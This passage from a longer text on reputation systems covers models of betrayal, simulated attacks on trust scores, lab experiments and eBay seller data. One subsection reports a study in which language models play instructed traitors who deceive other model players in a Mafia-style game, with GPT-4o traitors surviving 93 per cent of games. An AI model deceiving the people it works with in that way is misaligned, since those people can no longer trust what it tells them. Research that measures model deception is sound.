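Suppose x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 10, and each party has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to the next encounter. If one mark ends her career, she betrays in 7 per cent of encounters. If it takes two, she betrays in 38 per cent of encounters while her record is clean and in 7 per cent after the first mark. A truster would then do better dealing with someone who has cheated once than with someone who never has. If it takes three, she betrays slightly more than half the time while her record is clean. Trusters would then refuse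 to deal with any newcomer, so a three-mark system can't work.

Leniency benefits the trusted party but harms trusters. When it takes two marks rather than one to end her career, her expected lifetime payoff rises from 10.3 to 17.2, but the overall share of betrayals also rises, from 7 to 17 per cent. Aperjis and colleagues find that the two sides' preferences can differ greatly, although in some cases both prefer the same number of marks. They also show that telling trusters how many encounters a party has had makes no difference to behaviour in the long run.

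The result implies that a betrayal on someone's record makes further betrayals less likely. In the hidden-type models it makes them more likely, because it is evidence of a worse character. Real records probably reflect both effects. A recorded betrayal should worry a truster if people differ greatly in character, but it may reassure him if they differ mainly in the temptations they have met and another recorded betrayal would ruin them.

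Letting the marks expire would weaken the deterrent. If a single mark shut her out for ten periods and then disappeared, she would betray in about 24 per cent of encounters instead of 7 per cent, because she would keep some of her future business after a betrayal. But a permanent mark, like a permanent boycott, also punishes accidents. If one honest deal in twenty produced a false complaint, somebody who never cheated would be shut out after twenty deals on average under the one-mark rule.

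## Computer simulations: attackers against trust scores

The previous section worked out by hand what one attacker could do to a few simple trust scores. Computer scientists usually test such scores by simulation. They create a population of software agents that trade or exchange files, program some of them to cheat according to a fixed script, and measure the damage under different scoring rules. A simulation can include hundreds of agents, false reports and delays, which would soon make a calculation by hand impractical, but its results cover only the attacks that the programmer thought of.

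Much of the early work was on file-sharing networks. In these networks, computers, called nodes, download files directly from one another, and no central company can expel nodes that send fake files.

### Making an attacker pay

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, wanted to make it costly for a node to alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. They measure a node's behaviour at any moment by the share of its deals it honours, and define its cost as the long-run average of that share minus its trust score. An attacker adds to its cost while it behaves better than its score, because it is doing honest work that has not yet earned it full credit. It offsets some of this cost while it behaves worse than its score. A good scoring rule should make the cost high for attackers and keep honest nodes' scores close to 1.

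Their score combines current behaviour, history and recent change. With the weights from one of their tests, it is

score = 0.2R + 0.8H + g(R − H),

where R is the share of good reports in the current period and H is the average of R over the periods the system remembers. The number g is 0.05 if behaviour has improved and 0.2 if it has got worse, so a decline moves the score more than an equal improvement. A node with a perfect record that cheats everyone for one period drops from 1 to 0.6. A node that has cheated everyone for a long time gets only 0.25 for its first honest period.

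Suppose an attacker is honest for ten periods, cheats for ten and repeats, and the system remembers five periods. In each cycle, the attacker's behaviour exceeds its score by a total of 2.25 while it is honest, and its score exceeds its behaviour by a total of 1.8 while it cheats. Spread over 20 periods, the difference is a loss of about 0.02 per period. If g were the same for rises and falls, the two totals would be equal and the attacker would lose nothing, however long the memory, so forgetting alone does not hurt this attacker.

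Srivatsa and colleagues recommend weighting decline more heavily than history, but they tested a weight of 0.2 on decline and 0.8 or 0.9 on history. Even with these weights, the attacker's cost was higher than under a simple average, where it was almost zero. When the attacker switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods, its costs under memories of five, ten and fifteen periods were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. The weights on current behaviour and history also differed between the shortest and longest memories, so memory length may not explain the whole increase.

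Srivatsa and colleagues also tried attackers that switched at random times, held random levels of honesty for random periods, or changed gradually in a wave. These attackers' costs were 2.28, 2.08 and 1.36 times that of the regular switcher. They conclude that an attacker who knew the length of the memory would minimise its cost by switching at that interval, but they do not calculate the attacker's best plan. By their own measure, switching more slowly would lower the cost further, because the score matches the node's behaviour once that behaviour has stayed the same for longer than the memory. A node that always cheats everyone has a cost of zero. The measure leaves out what the attacker earns, so an attacker has no good reason to minimise it.

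An attacker who wants victims would decide when to cheat by watching its score rather than following a script, like the attacker in the previous section that cheats whenever its score is at least 0.8. If it has one deal per period and H is a plain average, it can cheat in two of every seven periods when the memory is five periods long, and in four of every seventeen when the memory is fifteen periods long. The longer memory raised the scripted attacker's cost almost fivefold, but it would reduce this attacker's cheating only from 29 to 24 per cent of deals. If H were a plain average of the whole record, this attacker could cheat in only 20 per cent of deals.

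Srivatsa and colleagues offer a harsher way to calculate H that gives the worst periods the most weight. A single period of total dishonesty then keeps H near zero until the system's records no longer include it, so the attacker can cheat in only one period in seven or one in seventeen. An honest node with one disastrous period would be shut out for as long.

### Longer memories and slower complaints

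A long memory takes up storage and computing time, so TrustGuard keeps a detailed record of recent periods and a coarser one of the distant past. It stores a value for the latest period, an average for the two before it, an average for the four before those, and so on, so that eight numbers cover about 256 periods. After each period, it updates every average by mixing in a little of the next more recent one. In a test with an attacker that switched between good and bad behaviour every 100 periods, a plain ten-period memory let the attacker regain a high score after only ten good periods, while with the compressed memory its earlier bad behaviour still lowered its score.

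Dellarocas found that longer records do not make a market more efficient. Srivatsa and colleagues argue that this finding assumes accurate reports and rational traders, and that history makes the score more stable when some reports are wrong.

Delays in settling disputes also help the attacker. In TrustGuard, two nodes exchange signed proofs before each deal, and only a node with a proof can file a report. An outside party settles disputes over missing proofs, but it may be offline at times, and an attacker can wait until then to cheat. The attacker's cost falls by 10 per cent if the offline periods last 5 per cent as long as the memory, and by about a third if they last 30 per cent as long.

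Attackers can also praise each other and slander honest nodes. In a simulated network of 1,024 nodes, Srivatsa and colleagues compared three ways to weigh reports. When all reports counted equally, errors grew almost in proportion to the number of malicious nodes. Giving more weight to reporters with high trust scores failed when even a few attackers colluded. The best method gave more weight to reporters whose past ratings resembled the user's own, and it stayed accurate even when many nodes colluded.

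### The con-man attack

In *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, Salehi-Abari and White (2010) give the attacker more knowledge. Their "con-man" behaves honestly until its score reaches a threshold, betrays once, rebuilds the score and repeats. They ask whether it can continue this cycle forever.

One of the rules they analyse, by Yu and Singh, gives scores between −1 and 1 and lets a betrayal count for more than an honest act. Suppose each honest act closes 10 per cent of the gap between a positive score and 1. With a betrayal weight of 0.3, a betrayal at a high score multiplies that gap by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An attacker who cheats whenever its score reaches 0.8 then needs only three or four honest acts to recover each time, however often it cheats. The rule is even weaker against an attacker with a long good record, whose gap is so small that it stays small after several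 betrayals. After 100 honest acts, it would take 26 betrayals in a row to bring the attacker's score below 0.8.

Salehi-Abari and White report proofs that the con-man can exploit several well-known rules indefinitely. It has to know the settings to exploit Yu and Singh's rule, but not to exploit plain beta scores, which Jøsang and Ismail use when old ratings don't fade. It can also exploit FIRE, in which old ratings fade exponentially, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the con-man must know the settings.

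Their own scheme, AER, requires more honest acts after each betrayal than after the previous one, with no upper limit. An attacker that repeats a fixed cycle therefore eventually fails. One that lengthens its honest spells could presumably keep cheating, but less and less often. The rising requirement could also hurt an honest trader who has occasional accidents, since each recovery would take longer until the next accident came before it was complete.

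Earlier simulations had shown some of these weaknesses, but only for particular settings, so Salehi-Abari and White wanted proofs. They also cite Kerr and Cohen, who devised several attacks on electronic marketplaces that use trust scores and examined how each attack affected each marketplace.

In 2015, Chae, DiPippo and Sun took up the problem of telling disguised attacks from accidents, which gets harder the less often the attacker cheats. Suppose 5 per cent of an honest trader's deals go wrong, and an observer starts with even odds and keeps the full record. If a trader's failure rate is 23 per cent, roughly the con-man's rate under Yu and Singh's rule with the settings above, the observer would need about 25 deals, on average, to become 99 per cent sure that the trader is cheating. If the attacker cheated only enough to double the normal failure rate to 10 per cent, the observer would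 need more than 200. The con-man therefore succeeds because the score discards evidence that would quickly expose the cheating, while a more restrained attacker is hard to detect with any rule.

### Delayed defectors in a tournament

In the simulations described so far, programmers wrote both the scoring rules and the attacks. In more recent ones, some of the agents learn. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Emergent Trust Learning", in which each agent has a trust level between −1 and 1. Good outcomes raise it, harmful ones lower it, and a further term pulls it towards its long-run average. High trust makes the agent repeat actions that have worked, and low trust makes it experiment or protect itself.

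Chen and colleagues entered this agent in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with games of 500 rounds. Each player earned 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator got nothing. The opponents included tit-for-tat, players who always cooperated, always defected or chose at random, and a "delayed defector" that cooperated at first and then defected. A game counted as a success for a player who averaged more than 2.5 per round. The trust-learning agent had the highest success rate, although Chen and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

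We can learn little about betrayal from this measure. A player that cooperates with the delayed defector and then defends itself perfectly averages more than 2.5 only if the defector switches after round 375. If the defector switches after round 416, even a player that never reacts and earns nothing from then on counts as successful. Chen and colleagues do not say when the defector switched.

The agent's lead over tit-for-tat could have come from games against the random player. Tit-for-tat averages 2.25 in those games and fails, while an agent that loses trust and always defects averages 3 and succeeds. The delayed defector also follows a fixed plan and does not observe the other agent's trust to decide when to defect.

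In another test, four agents on different floors of a tower shared food that came down from the top, and changed floors at random after each round. Trust-learning agents kept their success rate above 90 per cent, while two standard learning methods never achieved stable cooperation. When the experimenters forced the trust-learning agents to be greedy for 200 episodes, the agents then took about 3,000 episodes to get back above 90 per cent. None of the agents was trying to win trust in order to abuse it.

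### Trust that falls three times as fast

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents 20 simulated environments for "coopetition", in which firms or other parties cooperate and compete at the same time. In the trust environments, trust rises by 0.1 after a strongly cooperative act and falls by 0.3 after a strongly uncooperative one, as in the asymmetric rule from the previous section.

The rule comes from Pant and Yu's earlier report, *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (2025). They tried 78,125 combinations of settings, and trust fell a median of 3.0 times as fast as it rose (mean 3.47). This result looks like a consequence of the settings they chose, though they present it as evidence that the asymmetry emerges robustly. In a smaller search, they let the rate of increase range from 0.05 to 0.15 and the rate of decrease from 0.15 to 0.45. Pairing five evenly spaced values of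 each in every possible way gives ratios with a median of 3.0 and a mean of 3.48.

Pant and Yu's model also limits how far trust can recover after violations. The evidence for this limit is unclear, since they report a median recovery of 111 per cent in one place and a maximum of 54 per cent after severe violations in another.

An attacker could exploit the trust rule because it limits the effect of any single act. A contribution two units below the normal level reduces trust by 96 per cent as much as the largest possible shortfall does. When players contribute amounts such as 50 or 60, anyone who meant to betray a partner might as well contribute nothing.

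Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms in these environments and compared them with players who acted randomly, played tit-for-tat or always contributed a fixed share. In the trust environments, the best algorithm that trained each player separately earned 65,368 per episode, about 8 per cent more than the best algorithm that used shared information in training. Because this comparison was between learning methods, it does not show which defences work against betrayal.

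A separate audit tested late betrayal. All players contributed half of what they had until one stopped contributing at a set point between halfway through the game and the last 1 per cent. In 504 tests, the defector never gained while its partners lost. A player that reduced its contributions gradually over the last fifth of the game gained in six of the 20 environments, but by at most 0.41 per cent.

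This result offers limited reassurance because the partners followed a fixed plan, so the audit did not test whether a learning player would detect or prevent a betrayal. Stopping contributions completely may also be unprofitable even before any loss of trust. In the platform's basic payoff formula, a player keeps whatever it does not contribute and earns 20 ln(1 + a) from its own contribution, a. A player with 100 units who cuts its contribution from 50 to zero keeps 50 more but loses about 79. Cutting it to 25 keeps 25 more and loses only about 13, plus part of a joint bonus. Where this formula applies, total defection fails because it cuts the contribution too far, which could also explain why a gradual reduction was sometimes profitable.

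### Language models as traitors

In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), language models play a deception game based on the party game Mafia. Three of the ten players are traitors who know one another, and the other seven are "faithful" players who know only how many traitors there are. Each night the traitors eliminate a faithful player. Each day the survivors talk, then vote to remove someone, whose role becomes public. The faithful win if they remove every traitor, and the traitors win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. The models keep notes on earlier rounds, and the traitors have instructions to deceive.

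Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, using the same model for all ten players.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |

Curvo has no human results for comparison, but random voting gives a rough baseline. A faithful player who voted at random would name a traitor three times in eight on the first day, and half the time on the second if all the traitors were still in the game. GPT-4o's faithful players did far worse, so they were probably following false leads rather than guessing.

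Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. But GPT-4o played both sides in its games, so the experiment cannot show whether its traitors were unusually persuasive or its faithful players unusually easy to mislead. Games between different models would help answer this. Curvo calls the results preliminary, and all three models tested date from 2024.

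The game also leaves little time to build trust. If the faithful remove no traitor, they lose after the second vote, so a traitor only has to talk its way through two days. The sellers in the earlier sections could spend months building a good record to exploit.

### If the attacker can calculate

Simulating a scripted attacker can make a good rule look bad or a bad rule look good. Suppose customers pay the seller with θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 full price only if her score is at least 0.8. When her score is lower, she can rebuild it by filling small orders that earn her nothing. The scripted attacker from the previous section cheats whenever the score reaches 0.8, whereas a calculating seller cheats only if it increases her total profit.

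| Rule | Scripted attacker's long-run betrayals | Calculating seller's long-run betrayals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20% | 20% |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 23% | 14% |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Asymmetric, u = 0.1, w = 0.3 | 11% | 0% |

Fast forgetting performs worst against the scripted attacker, but it keeps the calculating seller honest. She gains 0.5 from one betrayal but loses two months of full-price trade, worth 0.86. With λ = 0.9, she can cheat one customer in seven without ever dropping below 0.8, so she has no reason to stop. The TrustGuard settings above would not deter her either if H were a plain average, because she would lose only one month of trade per betrayal, worth 0.45.

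The ranking also depends on her temptation. If θ were 0.7, fast forgetting would no longer keep her honest, but the asymmetric rule would, and it would continue to do so up to a θ of about 0.76. An experimenter comparing scoring rules therefore has to specify what the attacker earns and how much she values the future, as well as when she cheats.

None of these simulations calculated an attacker's most profitable response to the rule it faced. Salehi-Abari and White came closest. Their con-man uses its knowledge of the trust score to time each betrayal, but it cheats at the threshold even when waiting would be more profitable. Srivatsa and colleagues discussed an attacker who knows the length of the system's memory, but they did not work out that attacker's best plan. The simulations of the delayed defector and the late-betrayal audit fixed the switch to betrayal in advance. Curvo's traitors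 could adapt what they said, but they had no trust score to manipulate.

For a simple trust score, a computer can find the attacker's best response by working out whether honesty or betrayal leads to more profit at each possible value of the score. For a complicated one, an experimenter could train a learning algorithm to attack it, and platforms such as Coopetition-Gym already include suitable algorithms. A successful attack would prove that the score has a weakness, but if the attack failed, a better attacker might still succeed.

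## Laboratory experiments with people

In the equilibria described above, a customer has to revise his beliefs by Bayes' rule, work out when a tempted seller would start to cheat, and refuse to buy with exactly the right probability. Economists have paid people to play these games to see how closely they follow the theory.

### Eight lenders and one borrower

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, ran the experiment on which most later work builds. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender knows how the borrower treated the earlier ones and decides whether to make a loan. A borrower who gets the loan then repays it or defaults. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, give the payoffs, in an experimental currency:

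| Outcome | Lender | Tempted borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

The "honest" borrowers were ordinary participants who would lose money by defaulting. Everyone knew the share of honest borrowers, but only the borrower knew which payoffs applied. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reports that this share was 10 per cent in three sessions and 33 per cent in three others. In a typical session, the participants played about 70 to 100 of these eight-period games.

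A lender risks 110 to gain 30, so the trust cutoff is 79 per cent. A tempted borrower who repays gives up 90 of the 140 that a default would bring compared with no loan, so θ is 0.64. Nobody discounts the future within a session, so δ is 1. With 33 per cent honest borrowers, working backwards from period 8 gives the following predictions for a borrower who has never defaulted:

| Period | Reputation the lender needs | Tempted borrower repays | Repays if lenders expect extra honesty |
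|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.15 rising to 0.24 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 65% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 58% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 44% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |

Lenders should always lend in the first four periods. After that they should lend 64 per cent of the time, as long as no one has defaulted or refused a loan.

After many repetitions, people played roughly as the equilibrium predicts. Lenders made loans freely at the start of each game and seldom in periods 7 and 8. Tempted borrowers rarely defaulted early and usually defaulted in the last two periods if they got a loan. The default rate rose almost steadily in between. But tempted borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the equilibrium predicts. Some lenders also lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which never happens in the equilibrium.

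### The belief that people brought with them

Camerer and Weigelt explain the additional repayments with what they call a "homemade" prior. Lenders arrive believing that some borrowers will repay even though they would earn more by defaulting. To estimate the strength of this belief, Camerer and Weigelt found the first period with a significant number of defaults and calculated the belief that would make a tempted borrower start randomising in that period, at the observed rate of default.

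The answer was close to 17 per cent in both versions of the experiment. With 33 per cent of borrowers paid to be honest, the extra belief raises the starting reputation to 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 0.44. A calculating borrower can then repay for certain in period 4 as well, as the last column of the table shows.

Camerer and Weigelt next ran sessions in which no borrower had honest payoffs. The participants did not know that earlier sessions had included any. By backward induction, nobody should have lent or repaid anything, but people did both. The estimated belief was again about 17 per cent, which is just enough to start the lending, because at the payoffs above the first lender needs the borrower's reputation to be only 15 per cent.

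If the belief is accurate, a small group of naturally honest people has a large effect by the end of the game. In the 33 per cent version, the calculating borrowers gradually default and drop out while the honest ones remain. Almost half of the borrowers whose payoffs favour default, but who reach period 8 without defaulting, would be people who repay anyway.

The estimate of 17 per cent relied on very little data, since each calculation used behaviour from a single period. Schmidt later estimated the extra belief from all eight periods, after discarding the first third of each session as practice. His model allows for mistakes by assuming that a certain share of the players' actions are random. He included data from a later experiment by Ochs and Neral, described below.

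| Experiment | Extra belief, all sessions together | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 20% | 19–55% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest | 19% | 9–31% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest | 7% | 7–21% |
| Ochs and Neral, same payoffs as above | 6% | 5–11% |
| Ochs and Neral, smaller gain from default | 30% | 27–33% |

These data show no sign of a constant 17 per cent. Some extra belief is still necessary, because without it the equilibrium fits the sessions with no honest borrowers worse than tossing a coin for every decision. Statistical tests rejected the model with a fixed extra belief in only four of the 15 sessions. Schmidt also tried a model without reputations, in which people choose at random with probabilities that never change, and it fitted much worse.

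He had hoped to explain why lenders lent to defaulters by assuming that they allow for mistakes. If lenders start with a belief of 0.44 and think that chance decides 11 per cent of actions, a default lowers the borrower's reputation to 0.26 instead of zero, and the next lender intends to lend 29 per cent of the time. This version did worse, and the tests rejected it in 11 of the 15 sessions.

*An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information* (Anderhub, Güth and Engelmann, 1999) replaces honest participants with a robot that always rewards trust, which removes doubt about how the honest type will behave. The human participants choose their probabilities explicitly, so the experimenters can see who is randomising without inferring it from a long series of yes-or-no choices. The robot does not remove the homemade prior, though, because the human players may still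 be honest when it costs them money.

### Less temptation, more trust

The ten-period example predicts that raising the seller's temptation makes customers more willing to buy in the final periods, which looked doubtful. Ochs and Neral (1992) tested this prediction in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* by reducing what a tempted borrower could gain from a default. If the payoff for defaulting falls from 150 to 100 (an invented figure), θ falls from 0.64 to 0.44, and lenders in the final periods should lend 44 per cent of the time instead of 64. Borrowers should repay exactly as often as before, because their probabilities depend only on the lenders' possible gains and losses.

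With the original payoffs, Ochs and Neral got results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's. When they changed the payoffs, people responded systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Schmidt reports that the predictions failed for both lenders and borrowers. His own estimates suggest more trust, since his model can explain the sessions with the smaller temptation only if the share of honest borrowers is much larger.

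Ochs and Neral argue that a homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed cannot account for this. Assuming a fixed share of honest people would change when defaults begin, but lenders should still become less willing to lend when the temptation falls. People may instead be honest only when the gain from cheating is small enough. A participant who would refuse to cheat someone for 40 might do it for 90, and lenders who expect this would trust a less tempted borrower more.

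This failed prediction matters for any advice based on the mixed equilibrium. Making betrayal less profitable seems to have helped in the laboratory, although the theory predicts that it should make trusters warier near the end. The theory's overall pattern, in which tempted borrowers repay early in the game and default late, is more robust.

Comparing the two experiments requires some caution, because Ochs and Neral also shortened the game to six periods, matched each borrower with a single lender throughout, and had the experimenters repay loans automatically for honest borrowers. For the same payoffs, Schmidt estimated the rate of random behaviour at 14 per cent in the original experiment and 1 per cent in Ochs and Neral's. Any of these changes could explain the difference. The changes do not affect the comparison between high and low temptation, because Ochs and Neral made it within their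 own design.

The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online index, lists Ochs and Neral's experiment as a failed replication of Kreps and Wilson. The label is a little misleading, since Kreps and Wilson's paper is a mathematical analysis and the failure concerns one of its implications. The index has no record of anyone repeating Ochs and Neral's experiment.

### Learning how the game ends

Participants did not start out playing the equilibrium, which few of them could have calculated. In the sessions with no honest borrowers, Schmidt's estimate of the share of random actions falls from 48 per cent in the first third of the session to 34 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the last.

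In Camerer, Ho and Chong's explanation, lenders learn only from past results, lending more when lending has been profitable, and do not need to think about borrowers' types. Some borrowers realise how lenders learn and "teach" them to lend by repaying, then default when there is little left to gain from further teaching. The other borrowers learn from experience without planning ahead.

To test the teaching model, Camerer and colleagues estimated it on 70 per cent of the games in each session of Camerer and Weigelt's experiment and used it to predict the rest. It predicted 75.8 per cent of decisions correctly, modestly more than the 72.3 per cent for an equilibrium model that allowed for errors and a homemade prior. But the equilibrium model fitted best when it assumed that lenders expected 91 per cent of tempted borrowers to behave like honest ones, and it missed the sharp rise in defaults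 in periods 7 and 8. The teaching model predicted that rise but underestimated defaults in the last period. It classified 89 per cent of borrowers as teachers.

The two explanations imply different risks for lenders. If lenders reason about types, they know roughly when a borrower will become dangerous and can start refusing in time. If they only extrapolate, a borrower can exploit them whenever their experience so far has been good, and they learn to stop lending in the final periods only after seeing defaults in those periods of earlier games. In the estimated model, lenders gave earlier games almost full weight, so a lender deciding in period 7 drew on dozens of period 7s from earlier games as well as the six periods just played.

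Few people get that kind of practice outside the laboratory. A shopper may deal with one seller for years and never see how such a relationship ends. Laboratory lenders knew that the game would end after period 8 and had seen it end many times, so their caution in periods 7 and 8 probably overstates how well people protect themselves in a market. Participants also had only a few minutes of future trade to lose and no reputation at stake outside the experiment, which could make them quicker to default than a real borrower.

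### Regular customers who test more

*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports experiments with a chain-store game and a buyer–seller game. Players who would meet the same opponent again challenged that opponent's reputation significantly more often than players who would meet them only once. In the standard theory, it makes no difference whether a seller faces one returning customer or a series of new ones.

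In the experiments, people with reputations to protect were more predictable than the mixed equilibrium requires, so their past conduct told others more about what they would do next. Testing a doubtful seller is worth more to a regular customer, who can use what he learns in later purchases. A one-time customer bears the risk himself, while later customers get most of the benefit. Customers who each buy once may therefore learn about a seller who is tempted to cheat more slowly than they would if they could share the risk of testing her.

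Schmidt describes another experiment on the chain-store game, by Jung, Kagel and Levin. Backward induction again failed to describe behaviour in sessions where no firm had a reason to enjoy fighting. Firms built reputations in those sessions too, but in ways that persistently departed from the equilibrium and that a homemade prior could not explain.

### Cooperation with a known last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can cheat. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people cooperate more when they play a fixed number of rounds with the same partner than when they keep changing partners. They also cooperate more in early rounds than in late ones. This average pattern is what Kreps and colleagues would predict if players thought their partner might be playing tit-for-tat.

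Many participants do not behave as the model predicts, even when the averages fit it. A calculating player should cooperate up to some round and then defect for good. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, found that only a quarter of their participants played in a way consistent with building a reputation, and that people cooperated more than the model predicts. They suggested that other kinds of "irrational" partner might explain the difference. The idea is reasonable but hard to refute, because a modeller who can choose the unusual types freely can explain very different patterns of play.

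*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) tested expectations more directly by asking participants in each round how likely their partner was to cooperate. Their beliefs were fairly accurate overall, and most people chose strategies that made sense given those beliefs. When the number of rounds was fixed, however, they overestimated cooperation in the later rounds, a mistake that benefits a player who plans to defect late. People also tended to underestimate how many others were using less cooperative strategies than their own, so the most cooperative players may be the easiest to surprise.

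### Starting small

The case for raising stakes slowly assumes that people will accept small gains at first. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building Rational Cooperation on Their Own*, tested whether people would choose to do so. Two players played a prisoner's dilemma twice and could decide how to divide the total stakes between the rounds. In theory, the second round should be larger, but not too much larger. Players who would cooperate with a willing partner can then use the first round to learn whether they have one while less is at stake, and the larger second round gives players tempted to defect a reason to cooperate in the first.

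Participants learned to start small without being told to. They also gained more from starting small when they chose the schedule themselves than when the experimenters imposed the same one. Choosing to start small may itself reassure a partner, which an imposed schedule cannot do.

The experiment shows that smaller first stakes can increase cooperation, but because it has only two rounds, it is weak evidence about the much longer schedules of Hua and Watson. A tempted player could also cooperate in the small round and defect in the large one. A truster who mainly wants to avoid a large loss would want to know how often that happens, as well as whether total earnings rise.

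### Inspections and penalties

In an inspection game, a heavier penalty should make inspectors check less often and leave the rate of offending unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report two laboratory experiments in which heavier penalties made inspectors check less often, as predicted, but also reduced offending.

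They attribute this to limited strategic reasoning. People deciding whether to offend react to the size of the penalty but don't fully account for its effect on the inspectors. As with the smaller temptation in the lending game, people responded to their own payoffs, whereas in the mixed equilibrium each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. A restaurant owner who raises the penalty for fake olive oil may therefore get more honesty than the equilibrium predicts.

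This result might not hold against an experienced supplier, who has years of deliveries in which to notice that inspections have become rarer, while laboratory participants have only an hour or so. It most safely applies to trusters whose partners have had little chance to learn how often the trusters check.

### What a record does for trust

People can judge a partner by past behaviour or by promises, which are easy to make. In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich added a stage before the trust game in which investors could observe the other player's past behaviour or receive a message from them. Past behaviour mattered more than the messages.

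Earlier research had found that people who behave well under contracts and penalties may become less trusting or trustworthy once the enforcement ends. In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara (2015) tested whether reputation systems have the same effect. His web-based experiments simulated an online market and compared reputation systems with contracts and with repeated dealings between the same partners. Reputation systems did not have this effect, and could even leave people more trusting and trustworthy towards strangers afterwards.

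His finding is encouraging for markets in which most people are honest, since experience with ratings seems to strengthen their good habits. But that experience could also expose them to a seller who was honest only to gain from good ratings later, because they would keep trusting others in dealings where no rating protects them.

None of these experiments varied how quickly past behavior loses weight in a trust score, or let a player watch the score and choose when to cheat. The lending game could be adapted to do both. Lenders would see a score with a known forgetting factor instead of the full history, and borrowers would play long enough to rebuild the score after a default. If people default whenever their score is high, the scripted attackers in the simulations are realistic. If they default only when the gain exceeds the business they would lose, faster forgetting could deter them,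 as it does the calculating seller.

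## Field evidence: markets and a software project

Much of the early field research on reputation used the auction site eBay, which published every rating a seller received, so researchers could see roughly what a new customer saw.

### After the first bad rating

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. Their 2006 working paper of the same title describes the data in detail. Between October 2002 and March 2003 they collected data on auctions of four products: a gold coin, a set of silver coins, an IBM laptop and a Beanie Baby toy. They then gathered the full rating histories of the 819 sellers. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative.

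Details of old sales were no longer available, so Cabral and Hortaçsu used the number of ratings as a stand-in for the number of sales. About 41 per cent of the auctions they could check had led to a rating, and that share did not vary noticeably with the seller's size or record. They counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users seemed to read them that way.

When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent. Later negative ratings had much less effect.

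Poor service could explain this if it both drove customers away and produced the complaint. Cabral and Hortaçsu therefore looked at 41 first negatives that customers had given by mistake, with comments such as "Good transaction." Growth fell just as sharply after these, from 14 per cent a week to minus 12, which suggests that buyers were responding to the rating itself. Another possible explanation is that a busy week is more likely to bring a complaint because it contains more sales, and growth would fall back after such a week anyway. But growth should then also fall around second and third negatives, and the working paper finds no consistent drop there.

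Comparing prices across sellers gives much weaker results. Sellers with 2 per cent negative ratings got prices about 7.5 per cent lower than those with 1 per cent, but the relationship disappeared once Cabral and Hortaçsu allowed for a single dealer who ran almost half of the laptop auctions. Following the same seller before and after a complaint is more informative, because better sellers may also write clearer descriptions or accept more forms of payment.

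Sellers seem to change their behaviour, as buyers do. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first. In the working paper, laptop sellers averaged 93 ratings before their first negative and 59 more before their second. Several checks count against the alternative explanation that customers found it easier to complain about a seller who already had a complaint. Customers who left the first negative were no more critical of other traders than those who left later ones. A student who compared pairs of complaints without knowing their order judged the second to be nastier in 51 per cent of cases, about what chance would produce.

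Cabral and Hortaçsu prefer an explanation that follows Kreps and colleagues, in which a tempted seller works hard to protect a perfect record and makes less effort once it is gone. In the black-mark model described earlier, a mark instead made people more careful, because one more could end their careers, but an eBay seller with hundreds of good ratings could survive many more complaints.

### Cheating or bad luck

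In January 2004 Cabral and Hortaçsu checked which of the 819 sellers were still in business. They found that 152 had made no recent trades and another 104 no longer had accounts. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to have left. Among those who had left but whose ratings were still visible, 4.4 per cent of the last 25 ratings were negative, compared with 1.6 per cent over their whole careers.

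This is roughly what we would expect if tempted sellers cheat more as the end approaches. One seller in the sample had 22,755 positive ratings and then received 11 negatives in her last 25 ratings. But few sellers can have behaved like her, because a rate of 4.4 per cent is only about one complaint in 25 ratings. If the whole increase came from sellers with 11 complaints in their last 25 ratings, they would be about one in fifteen of those who left.

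Bad luck could produce the same pattern. Cabral and Hortaçsu imagine a seller who has to move farther from a shipping depot. Her parcels arrive late, customers complain, and she gives up. Her ratings worsen just before she leaves, but she leaves because of the complaints and never planned to cheat anyone. An honest seller who falls ill or loses a reliable supplier would leave a similar record. Cabral and Hortaçsu say that anecdotes point to deliberate cheating in many cases, but that their data fit both explanations.

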